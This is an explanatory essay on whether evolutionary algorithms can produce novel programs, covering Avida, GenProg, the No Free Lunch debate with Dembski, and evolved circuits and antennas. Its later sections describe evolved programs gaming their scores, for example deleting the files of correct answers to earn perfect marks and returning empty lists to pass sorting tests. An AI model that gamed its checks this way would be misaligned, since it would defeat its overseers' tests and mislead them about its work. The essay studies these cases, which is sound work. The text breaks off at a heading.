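A neutral network is a set of genomes that all behave the same way under the test and are connected by single mutations. A population can drift across the network without lowering its score, and mutations from different parts of it can lead to different new behaviours. But an algorithm that keeps only mutants that score higher than their parents prevents this drift, so it will discard 01110000 and never take the path through it.

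Schulte and colleagues repeatedly mutated an insertion sort, a simple sorting program, with 175 lines of assembly code. They discarded every mutant that failed a test and continued from those that passed. After 250 steps they had 100 programs that still sorted correctly, each 250 neutral mutations (ones that left the program passing its tests) away from the original. The share of mutations that were neutral rose along the way. It still rose slightly when the researchers excluded mutants longer than the original, so the programs were not just filling up with useless instructions.

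Stevens argues that the next mutation will probably kill the program. About 26% of single mutations to the insertion sort were neutral. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of 250 random mutations in a row all being harmless would be about 1 in 10¹⁴⁶. Stevens is right that a mutant with a fatal error never runs again, but its parent can still be copied. An algorithm that tests after each mutation and goes back to the parent after a failure needs about four attempts per harmless mutation, or roughly 1,000 for all 250.

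Neutral changes can also become useful when the demands on a program change. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and made 5,000 neutral mutants of each one, using tests that did not detect the bugs. They then ran separate tests for the bugs. Of the 55,000 mutants, 207 (about 0.4%) had repaired at least one bug. Together they fixed 12 of the 55 bugs, in eight of the programs.

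About 88% of these repairs left the faulty code alone and changed the program more than five lines away, so that the bug no longer had an effect. Mutation most easily fixed bugs that matched what its operators could do, such as those that needed a statement deleted. It never fixed one bug, a call to the wrong function. A repair would have required the right call, with exactly the right parameters, to exist already elsewhere in the program.

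Researchers are still uncertain how much neutral networks contribute to evolution in software. Schulte and colleagues had no definitive evidence that these networks explain the success of automated repair, and in 2025 Le Goues and colleagues still listed the causes and effects of mutational robustness as open questions.

### Simplicity bias

Even when every behaviour is possible, some turn up much more often than others. One example is a small circuit with two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. Two lower gates each read two values, and each value can be either x or y, so a gate can read the same input twice. A third gate combines their results. Each of the three gates can be AND, OR, NAND or NOR (the last two give the opposite results to AND and OR). The genome uses two bits to choose each gate and one bit to choose each of the four values the lower gates read, which makes ten bits and 1,024 possible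 genomes.

Such a circuit can behave in 16 ways, because it outputs a 0 or a 1 for each of the four combinations of inputs. If the genomes were spread evenly across these behaviours, each would have 64.

| Behaviour | Genomes for each |
|---|---|
| Always 0, or always 1 (two behaviours) | 144 |
| AND, OR, NAND, NOR (four) | 80 |
| Copy or reverse a single input (four) | 48 |
| One input without the other, or the opposite of that (four) | 48 |
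| Inputs differ, or inputs match (two) | 16 |

A random genome is nine times as likely to produce "always 0" as "inputs differ". Many arrangements of the gates ignore the inputs, but only a few detect a difference, and those need all three gates to work together.

This tendency towards simple results is called simplicity bias, and it has a general explanation. Suppose that the first *k* bits of a genome fully specify a behaviour and then tell the program to stop. If the genome has *L* bits, the other *L* − *k* can be anything. At least 2^(*L*−*k*) of the 2^*L* genomes therefore produce that behaviour, a share of at least 2^(−*k*). If a behaviour needs 10 bits, at least one genome in 1,024 produces it. If it needs 30 bits, only about one in a billion may do so. Longer genomes don't change these minimum shares.

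The strength of the bias depends on the representation. In the original walking example the bias is mild, since 44 genomes end on the most common finishing square and 20 end on the rarest. Selection can also counteract the bias, because a rare variant that scores well may leave many copies once it appears.

Simplicity bias supports one part of premise 3, since the designer's choice of representation does influence the results, often heavily. But the designer need not have planned this influence. A designer could choose these gates because they are easy to simulate, without knowing that more than a quarter of the genomes would ignore their inputs.

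### Repairing and improving human-written code

Engineers have also used mutation to fix real programs. The best-known system is GenProg, which Le Goues and colleagues first described in 2009. It starts with a C program, a set of tests that the program passes, and at least one test that it fails because of a bug. GenProg deletes, copies and reorders code at random to make variants of the program. It then makes new variants by mutating and combining those that pass the most tests, and repeats this until one passes them all.

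GenProg relies on the code needed for a repair already being somewhere in the program, because it does not invent code. Researchers call this assumption the plastic surgery hypothesis. GenProg works partly because most bugs are small. According to Le Goues and colleagues, the repairs usually change only one or two lines.

Some repairs differ from what a programmer would write. In OpenLDAP, a directory server, an attacker could crash the program with a request whose identifying number, or tag, was very large. The developers removed some unnecessary checks from the loop that read these tags. GenProg deleted the whole loop, leaving the program unable to handle tags above 127. OpenLDAP uses only 30 tags, so the two repairs behaved identically in practice.

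Another repair closed a security hole in the web language PHP but left PHP unable to replace single characters in text. Le Goues and colleagues tested repairs of this hole on 12,000 past requests to a web server, and the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero, but a user who needed the deleted feature would still have found the program broken. Passing the tests without meeting the full requirements, which researchers call overfitting, has remained a central problem in automated repair.

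Genetic improvement extends the method beyond fixing bugs. Petke describes it as using automated search to find improved variants of software. Le Goues and colleagues cite later work that reduced programs' running time or energy use by finding variants that behaved differently but acceptably.

These results contradict premise 2, because random edits have repaired and improved code that people wrote for practical use. But up to 2018 nobody had evolved a substantial program from scratch, and these results are consistent with that. GenProg starts with a program that already does nearly everything its users want, and changes a line or two. Building something larger by mutation would take many such changes, with selection keeping each useful one while the search for the next continued.

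## How selection accumulates small changes, and whether it was given the answer

In cumulative selection, each generation starts from what the previous one kept. A program that needs a hundred useful changes can then get them one at a time, as long as most of them raise the score, rather than having to get them all in the same copy.

### Guessing a string of bits

Suppose the goal is to find one particular string of *n* bits. A program that guesses at random needs about 2ⁿ guesses on average. An evolutionary algorithm with a single parent works like this:

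```
parent = random string of n bits
repeat:
    copy the parent
    flip each bit of the copy with probability 1/n
    if the copy matches the target in at least as many places
        as the parent does, the copy becomes the parent
```

If *k* of the *n* bits are still wrong, a copy improves when it flips one of them and leaves the rest alone. The chance of that is slightly more than *k*/(e*n*), where e is about 2.718, so the average wait for an improvement is at most e*n*/*k* copies. With 100 bits, half of them wrong at the start, the first improvement takes about five copies and the last about 270. The waits add up to roughly e*n* ln *n* copies.

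| Bits (*n*) | Random guesses (2ⁿ) | Copies with one parent (e*n* ln *n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 63 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 163 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1,252 |

At a million trials a second, random guessing would take about 40 million billion years to find the 100-bit string, while the one-parent algorithm would take about a thousandth of a second.

The algorithm is fast only because the score gives credit for partial success. If every string except the right one scored 0, each copy would tie with its parent, and the algorithm would change the string at random until it hit the target by luck, which would again take something like 2ⁿ trials. Friedberg's learning machine had the same trouble with tasks that it had to get right all at once.

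### The weasel program

Richard Dawkins compared random guessing with cumulative selection in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), using a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. There are about 10⁴⁰ ways to fill its 28 places with letters and spaces. Dawkins's program started from a random phrase, copied it with occasional errors, and bred from whichever copy most resembled the line. It produced the line within a few dozen generations.

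Defenders of the objection are right that the program contained the line from the start. The 100-bit string was also stored in advance. The one-parent algorithm gets information about its target only through the decision to keep or discard each copy, and each decision conveys at most one bit. It therefore needs at least about 100 trials to find an unknown 100-bit string, and in practice needs over 1,000. All 100 bits come from the stored target. Dawkins warned that the program was misleading in this respect, because living things do not evolve towards a distant target.

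Scores differ in how much of the answer they reveal. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who defends intelligent design, and Robert Marks, an electrical engineer, treat the weasel program as a search that freezes each letter once it is right. They note in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009) that such a search can find a string of bits of any length in two guesses, because the first reveals which bits are wrong and the second flips them. Dawkins didn't describe any freezing, and the one-parent algorithm doesn't freeze anything either. It checks only whether the total has fallen, and it can lose a bit that was already right.

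Dembski and Marks also analyse a search that flips exactly one bit per trial and keeps improvements. Starting with every bit wrong, it takes *n*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) flips on average, or about 519 for 100 bits. So they accept that accumulation is fast, but they dispute whether the search finds the answer itself or is given it by the programmer.

### Rewarding a function instead of a genome

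The weasel program compares each genome with a stored genome. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) instead describes an experiment that rewarded programs only for what they did. The experiment used Avida, the system of self-copying programs that Stevens criticised.

Each population began with 3,600 copies of one ancestor, a program of 50 instructions. Fifteen of these did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. Each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing to another of Avida's 26 possible instructions, and each offspring also had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. Each offspring replaced a neighbouring program on a grid. Programs with more processor time copied themselves faster. Each run lasted for nearly 16,000 of the ancestor's generations.

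A program could earn extra processor time by performing logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest was EQU, short for "equals", which compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. A program had to get all 32 bits right to earn the reward. The only logic instruction available was NAND, the opposite of AND. EQU needs at least five NANDs. Here is one way to do it, with the result for each pair of input bits A and B:

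| Step | Calculation | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A NAND A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | NOT A |
| 2 | B NAND B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | NOT B |
| 3 | step 1 NAND step 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A OR B |
| 4 | A NAND B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A NAND B |
| 5 | step 3 NAND step 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A EQU B |

The first four steps produce simpler functions, which Lenski and colleagues also rewarded. The reward doubled with each extra NAND a function needed.

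| NANDs needed | Functions | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT, NAND | 2 |
| 2 | AND, "A or not B" | 4 |
| 3 | OR, "A and not B" | 8 |
| 4 | NOR, XOR (the inputs differ) | 16 |
| 5 | EQU | 32 |

A program could earn each reward only once, and its rewards were multiplied together. A program that performed all nine functions ran more than 33 million times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

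No single mutation of the ancestor could produce even the simplest function, but 23 of the 50 populations evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues traced one of these lineages, counting a step each time an offspring differed from its parent. EQU appeared at the 111th step. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 lowered it. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the function. Only eight of those 35 came from the ancestor. Another 26 came from earlier mutations, and one came from the mutation that produced EQU.

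### Different solutions, and harmful steps on the way

The 23 populations found many different solutions. Their first programs to perform EQU ranged from 49 to 356 instructions, and the number of instructions that EQU depended on ranged from 17 to 43. The lineages took 51 to 721 steps to reach EQU. Lenski and colleagues' own handwritten program for EQU had 19 instructions. The figure of 17 is an undercount, so it doesn't show an improvement on the handwritten program. The evolved program had some duplicate parts, and removing them one at a time did no damage.

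In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced, the mutation just before EQU disabled NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had that genome. The next mutation produced EQU. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation or only happened to follow it, they reversed that mutation in the first program that performed EQU, and the program lost the function. In five of the 23 populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it.

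These cases are evidence against the idea that the rewards guided each population through a fixed series of improvements. A designer planning a route to EQU would be unlikely to include a step that halves fitness. The one-parent algorithm could not have taken these routes, because it discards every harmful mutant.

### Removing the simpler rewards

Lenski and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer rewards. In one set of runs, they removed the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, testing all 36 possible combinations. In another, they rewarded only EQU.

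| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations with no simpler rewards had more chances than the others, testing an average of 21.5 million different genomes each, compared with 12.2 million in the runs with all nine rewards. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of 50 instructions, and without rewards for partial success, selection could not narrow the search.

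The control supports the objection in one respect, since EQU never evolved unless the researchers also rewarded simpler functions. Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say that they had "stacked the deck", and answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, so an experiment that provides them is a fair test of the theory. That is a good answer for a biologist, but someone who asks whether the result was planned will still want to know how much the researchers' choice of rewards contributed to it.

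The researchers did not need to know which simpler functions would serve as steps toward EQU. At least one population evolved EQU in each of the 36 reduced sets, so no single function or pair of functions was essential. The drop from 46% to 34% is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The 2003 result depended on large rewards as well as on rewards for intermediate steps. The smallest reward in that experiment doubled a program's speed. Nelson and Sanford, in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, found that no new logic functions evolved in Avida when mutations changed fitness by about 7.5% or less.

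Avida computes the correct output for EQU to check a program's answer, so in that sense the answer was in the system from the beginning. But the ancestor had no sequence of instructions that performed EQU, and the reward did not favour any particular sequence over another that gave the same output. The weasel program's score, by contrast, specified every letter of the winning genome.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

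The objection also has a mathematical version, which applies to every search algorithm and so does not depend on the details of Avida. It starts from a theorem about averages. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search algorithms perform equally well when one averages over every possible fitness function. In symbols, for any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂,

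Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where each sum runs over all possible fitness functions *f*, *m* is the number of different genomes the algorithm has tested, and *d* is the list of scores it has found. The theorem assumes a finite number of genomes and scores. It counts only tests of genomes that the algorithm has not tried before, and it gives every fitness function equal weight.

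An example with three genomes, X, Y and Z, is small enough to check. If each genome scores either 0 or 1, there are eight ways to assign the scores. An algorithm that tests X and then Y finds a 1 in six of the eight cases and misses when X and Y both score 0. An algorithm that tests X and then Z also succeeds in six cases and misses when X and Z both score 0. An algorithm that uses X's score to choose between Y and Z still succeeds in six.

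Wolpert and Macready concluded that an algorithm that beats random search on some problems must do worse on the rest. Averaged over all problems, an algorithm that always moves to a higher score is no better at finding the maximum than one that always moves to a lower score. They argued that an algorithm performs well when it matches the kind of problem, and they wanted to know how to choose algorithms that match.

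Dembski applied the theorem to evolution in his book *No Free Lunch* (2002). As Häggström's 2007 paper *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* sets out, Dembski argues that blind search has no realistic chance of finding anything as complex as an animal, and that by the theorem no other search does better on average. If evolution nevertheless succeeds, the search and the fitness function must already suit each other. Dembski concludes that the complexity was there from the start, and that its only known source is intelligence.

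### Active information

Dembski and Marks later proposed a way to measure how much help a search has had. Let *p* be the probability that a blind search succeeds, and *q* the probability that the assisted search succeeds with the same number of trials. The active information, in bits, is

log₂(*q*/*p*).

It is zero if the assisted search does no better than blind search, and negative if the assistance makes things worse.

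Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. There are 100,000 combinations, so someone with eight tries has a chance of 8 in 100,000. If that person learns that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain and the chance rises to 8 in 3,125. That is 32 times the original chance, and log₂ 32 = 5, so the hint provides five bits of information. Someone who believed a false hint that every digit was odd would never open the lock.

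The same formula applies to the weasel line. A search that freezes correct letters has a 52% chance of finishing within 100 guesses, while 100 blind guesses have a chance of about 8 × 10⁻³⁹. The active information is about 125.6 bits, compared with 126.5 bits for a search certain to succeed. Nearly all of the search's success comes from the assistance, as one would expect of a program that contains the answer.

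Nobody knows *p* for Avida, because we can't count how many of the 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ genomes perform EQU. But Dembski and Marks allow other baselines, and the runs that rewarded only EQU can serve as one. None of the 50 populations in those runs evolved EQU, so the true success rate is probably below 6%. With all nine rewards, 46% of populations evolved it. By this baseline, the rewards for simpler functions added at least about three bits, and possibly far more.

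Dembski and Marks conclude that it is wrong to call evolutionary algorithms "creators of novel information". They argue that the information comes from the programmer, who builds knowledge of the problem into the search. They ask researchers to report both how hard a problem is for blind search and how much help the algorithm had. This would be reasonable, because engineers do adjust the scoring until a search works, and reports of impressive results can omit that work.

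### Whether blind search is the right comparison

Häggström, a mathematical statistician, accepts the theorem but rejects Dembski's use of it. He shows that weighting every fitness function equally is the same as drawing each genome's score independently at random. Searching such a space is like looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled, face-down deck. No order of turning over the cards is better than any other, because seeing some cards doesn't help the player guess which of the remaining ones is the ace.

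Real fitness functions are different, because similar genomes tend to have similar fitness. Häggström calls this clustering. Without it, changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as assembling a new genome at random, and human DNA mutates often enough that nobody would be alive.

Software shows clustering too. Many of the mutant programs that Schulte and colleagues tested still passed every test, which would almost never happen if neighbouring programs' scores were independent. If Schützenberger had been right about programs, the theorem would have been a serious obstacle to evolving them.

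Some other replies to Dembski are weaker. Häggström criticises the biologist Allen Orr for claiming that the theorem fails when the fitness function changes over time, because Wolpert and Macready proved a version of it for that case.

Dembski and Marks answered Häggström, and he replied in October 2007. The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary biology, announced his reply in a post, *Häggström* (2007), whose heading sums up his case that a uniform distribution is a model assumption. In their 2009 paper, Dembski and Marks justify the assumption by the principle of insufficient reason, an old rule of probability that treats all outcomes as equally likely when one has no prior knowledge.

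The rule of giving all fitness functions equal weight is less neutral than it seems. Häggström's *How objective is objective Bayesianism and how Bayesian?* compares fitness functions with pictures. If all possible images are equally likely, a random image is almost certain to be a featureless grey. Yet someone who knows nothing about a photograph still has good reason to expect shapes in it. In the same way, giving all fitness functions equal weight means being almost certain that the scores have no structure. Another critic, quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Another smackdown of Dembski & Marks* (2009), argued that scientists should judge a model's assumptions by how well the model predicts and describes, not by how far the assumptions depart from a uniform distribution.

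*Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"* (Elsberry and Shallit, 2009) makes a related objection to an earlier measure of Dembski's. One of Dembski's examples is a county official in New Jersey who put his own party first on the ballot in 40 elections out of 41. A fair coin would produce a result that lopsided about once in 50 billion times, so Dembski infers design. Elsberry and Shallit agree that the coin is an implausible explanation. But Dembski compared the result only with the coin, and rejecting one explanation does not establish another. They also mention the regular radio pulses, 1.337 seconds apart, that Jocelyn Bell discovered in 1967. Her team considered an intelligent source, but the pulses came from a spinning neutron star.

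Active information has the same limitation. A tiny *p* rules out blind guessing, which nobody proposed as an explanation of what evolutionary algorithms find. By definition, log₂(*q*/*p*) is positive whenever a search does better than blind guessing. It measures the size of the improvement but doesn't identify the cause. Anyone can also calculate it afterwards for an outcome the designer never had in mind. If an algorithm reliably exploited a flaw in its score, the active information for that exploit would be high, even though nobody had put knowledge of the flaw into the program.

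### The search for a search

Dembski and Marks make a further argument in *The Search for a Search* (2010), which does not depend on biology. They ask where the assistance for a successful search comes from. Perhaps one first has to find a good search.

This seems to lead back to a designer because a good search is itself hard to find by chance. Suppose a search is picked at random from a collection whose members succeed, on average, with the blind probability *p*. At most a fraction *p*/*q* of them can succeed with probability *q* or better, because otherwise the average would be higher than *p*. For the lock, *p*/*q* is 1/32, so the chance of picking a search that provides five bits of active information is at most 1 in 32. Each further bit halves that maximum chance. If something helped choose the search, one can ask where that help came from, and so on.

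The calculation is correct, but it again assumes a uniform distribution, this time over searches instead of fitness functions. It needs a reason to treat a random choice among all logically possible searches as the relevant alternative, since most of those searches have nothing to do with copying or fitness. Häggström explains clustering in nature by the tendency of similar causes to have similar effects, which is true of most physical processes and doesn't require a designer.

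The dispute continued in 2014, when Winston Ewert, a former student of Marks, published a critique of Avida and four other programs. The Panda's Thumb's *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014) answered the part about Avida. Later that year, Dembski complained that the biologist Joe Felsenstein had overlooked his most recent paper, on the cost of successful searches. Felsenstein conceded that he should have cited it, and *Fitness surfaces and searches* (Felsenstein and English, 2015) discussed it. Dembski has not changed his mind, and in a January 2026 episode of the podcast ID the Future, *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins*, he discusses a law by which a search only redistributes information that already existed elsewhere.

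### What the designer supplies

Dembski and Marks's objection is stronger for software than for biology, because an evolutionary algorithm has a designer. A search has to fit its problem to beat blind guessing, and in Avida people supplied much of that fit by rewarding simpler functions. A reply to the objection therefore cannot claim that selection works without such a fit.

A search can suit its problem without containing the solution. All 50 of the original Avida populations had the same ancestor, instructions and rewards, and differed only in their random numbers. Twenty-seven never found EQU, and the other 23 reached it by different routes and with different programs. The rewards made it much more likely that a population would find some program for EQU, but did not determine which one. The researchers designed the test, but could not have worked out any of the 23 programs from the table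 of rewards.

Premise 3 is therefore false for the particular solution that evolved, if "within what the programmer wrote" means that the programmer had already supplied it. The objection still holds for the function itself, because Lenski and colleagues planned for programs to perform EQU: they chose it, gave it the highest reward and hoped that it would evolve.

The need for a score that rewards partial success also limits what designers can get from evolution, because nobody knows how to write one for most large programs. Half of a working payroll system, for example, may be no more useful than none of it.

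## Unforeseen solutions to goals the designer set

Premise 4 is that selection rewards only what the programmer asked for. This is true of the score as written, but a fitness function measures a result, such as a distance, a voltage or the number of tests passed, and usually doesn't specify how the genome should produce it. In the walking example, walking to the last square and stepping backwards onto it get the same score.

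Evolution may produce the intended result by unexpected means, as in Avida, where populations evolved many different programs for EQU. It may also produce something that scores highly but defeats the designer's purpose. Engineers who evolved electronic hardware in the 1990s and 2000s documented both outcomes in detail.

### A circuit that tells two tones apart

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) gives a full account. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells. A computer sets what each cell does, and which neighbours it takes input from, by writing bits into the chip's memory. Thompson used a ten-by-ten corner of the grid. The genome was the 1,800 bits that configured those cells, and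 no genome could damage the chip.

The task was to distinguish a tone of 1 kilohertz (1,000 cycles a second) from one of 10 kilohertz, with the output settling at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A human designer would normally use a clock or timing component to measure the length of each cycle, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while a cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. Many people thought the task was impossible.

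To score a genome, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the output voltage over each burst. Fitness was proportional to

|*k*₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)|.

Thompson chose the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂, which are nearly equal, so that a circuit that simply passed its input to its output would score 0. Without this correction, such circuits got a small score and the search could not get past them. An earlier scoring method had also failed, because it registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold and so gave no credit for small improvements.

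The population had 50 genomes. Each new generation consisted of the previous generation's best genome, unchanged, and 49 offspring, which had an average of 2.7 mutations each and often combined pieces from two parents.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| Start | A constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
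| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct except for rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct |

By generation 2,800 the two outputs had swapped. This did not affect the score, because the formula uses only the size of the gap between them. Thompson ran the algorithm for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

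The circuit did what Thompson had hoped, but not in a way any engineer would have planned. He searched for the largest set of cells he could hold at a constant value without affecting the output, and found that only 32 cells mattered. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them constant severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used its result. Thompson thought these cells probably affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

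The cells were not working as ordinary logic gates either. A gate is a group of transistors that normally switches fully on or fully off, and designers avoid arrangements in which it does anything else. Thompson's score did not exclude such arrangements. Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that later analysis found the timing relied on a subtle analogue property, possibly parasitic capacitance. This is the small electric charge that wires and components store without being designed to.

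This reliance on physical details made the circuit sensitive to temperature and to its location on the chip. It worked over the 10°C temperature range that occurred during evolution, but made errors when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded the final population into a different part of the same chip, the best genome's score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

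### A radio instead of an oscillator

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Designers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but large capacitors are difficult to build into a chip, so he left them out. His equipment had ten transistors and a grid of electronic switches that could connect them. The genome determined which switches were closed.

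At first Layzell rewarded only oscillation, but a random arrangement of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate, so selection had nothing to work on. He then gave credit for any output signal, even noise. Bird and Layzell, who published the results in 2002, give the fitness function as

*a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|) if *f* is above 60 hertz, and *a* otherwise.

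Here *a* is the strength of the signal, *f* is its average frequency, *f*target is 25 kilohertz and *k* is a constant. The last bracket is largest when *f* equals *f*target. The lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, taken over two thousandths of a second, are *f*min and *f*max. They are equal if the signal is steady.

Layzell set the 60-hertz limit because mains electricity in Britain runs at 50 hertz, and he did not want a circuit to earn points for picking that up. So he had foreseen that a circuit might use a signal from its surroundings, and he had blocked the most obvious source.

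Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably, producing a weak output whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and the waves were steady enough during the short test to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The switches had also become part of the circuit, although Layzell had included them only to connect the transistors.

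This could happen because circuits earned credit for signal strength. Without that credit, Layzell would probably have had no oscillators. But amplifiers earned it too, and an amplifier with an aerial has most of what a radio needs.

Even some of the real oscillators depended on their surroundings. One kind worked until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. It worked again after the computer reloaded it, whether or not the iron was on, but not if the computer set the switches in a different order. In earlier experiments, circuits had stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was observing them with, because current had been flowing through it to earth.

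Bird and Layzell could not fully explain the oscillators. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. They also simulated the circuits with all the parasitic capacitance they expected in the real ones, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate.

### An antenna for three satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission used three satellites, each about half a metre across, to measure the effects of solar activity on the Earth's magnetic field. Their antennas had to weigh less than 165 grams, fit into a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide, and send a strong enough signal in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from the antenna's axis. A contractor designed one by hand. Separately, Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, used two evolutionary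 algorithms to design one.

Both algorithms evolved the shape of one wire arm and then made four copies of it. One had a population of 200, and its genome was a small program with commands such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle", which could produce a branched arm. The other had a population of 50, and its genome was a list of coordinates for an unbranched arm. Runs lasted at most 100 generations. Standard software simulated how each antenna would perform.

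For the branching antennas, the fitness function multiplied three penalties: one for signal reflected back towards the transmitter, one for weak signal in the required directions, and one for the number of directions in which the signal fell below a minimum. The lowest product was best. Because nobody can bend wire exactly to plan, the engineers simulated each design several times with small random errors in its angles and thickness, and counted only the worst score.

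The best branching antenna met the requirements in a NASA test chamber, except that it reflected slightly too much signal, which Lohn and colleagues blamed on the test equipment. They described its shape as organic-looking and thought expert designers would probably not have produced it. Its genome had up to a dozen turning commands in a row where two would have been enough.

That antenna never flew, because NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit during the antenna's flight tests, and the antennas now also had to send a signal within 40 degrees of the axis. The antenna had four identical arms, and this symmetry prevented it from sending any signal straight along the axis. Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that the team switched to a single unbranched arm, changed the fitness function and had a new prototype within a month. The new design went into space on 22 March 2006, the first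 computer-evolved hardware to do so.

Each satellite carried two antennas, so the team compared pairs on a model of the satellite. Two of the contractor's antennas achieved 38% efficiency, two evolved antennas achieved 93%, and one of each achieved 80%. This comparison is not a general test of evolution against engineers, because the team was measuring its own product and the contractor had designed its antenna for the original orbit.

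The algorithm produced the bends in the wire, but people supplied a lot of the design. They chose to use a wire antenna, set the number of arms and the target signal for each angle, and then selected the best result from many runs.

### Four kinds of surprise

Lehman and colleagues sort their anecdotes of digital evolution into four categories. In the first, misspecified fitness functions, the score does not match what the experimenter wants. Peter Krcah, for instance, wanted to evolve simulated creatures that jumped. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored each creature by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole. They toppled over, swinging the foot of the pole into the air, and scored almost ten times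 as well as earlier jumpers without jumping.

Lehman and colleagues call the second category unintended debugging, because evolution exposes an error in the software or hardware. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored values rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft or the pilot. The marker in the walking example reached square 7 through the same kind of error.

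In other cases, evolution finds a legitimate solution that is better than the experimenters expected. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to walk after an injury. They evolved the fastest gait for every combination of how long each foot touched the ground, and assumed that the robot could not walk if no foot ever touched it. The algorithm found a gait in which the simulated robot turned onto its back and walked on its elbows.

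The last category is convergence with biology. One of Krcah's swimming creatures had a tiny fin with no apparent function. It had started as a large block that later got in the way. Mutation in this system could alter a body part but never remove one, so selection favoured mutations that shrank the block and moved it to where it did least harm. The fin resembles a vestigial organ, such as the remains of hind legs in whales.

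### Good solutions and high scores

Premise 4 depends on whether the designer got what they wanted. The elbow-walking robot and the ST5 antenna achieved the intended result in unexpected ways. The radio, the toppling creatures and the overloaded aircraft brake scored well but were useless for the intended purpose. In some cases, the answer depends on where the result will be used. Thompson's circuit succeeded in his laboratory but would have been a poor product for outdoor work.

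Ordinary code can also score highly without doing what the designer wanted. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg, the automated repair system, on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another repair experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One mutant deleted the files, after which it and the rest of its generation received perfect scores. In a third experiment, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and some variants stayed within the limit by sleeping forever, which used none.

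Lehman and colleagues observe that a loophole is often simpler than the intended task. Simplicity bias gives a reason to expect evolution to find such loopholes, since more genomes are likely to encode the simpler behaviour. The same bias can favour good solutions. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots that drove towards a light. They wondered whether evolution would find a well-known design that steers by delicate corrections, but many robots spun in loops that drifted towards the light. They found that an extremely large part of the search space produced spinning and only a tiny part produced the standard design. Spinning was also more reliable, because it still worked at high speed and the robots got stuck in corners less often.

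Fitness functions also leave out things that experts consider too obvious to mention. One algorithm designed a lens system that was twice as good by the formal specification as the best known designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

### Correcting the score

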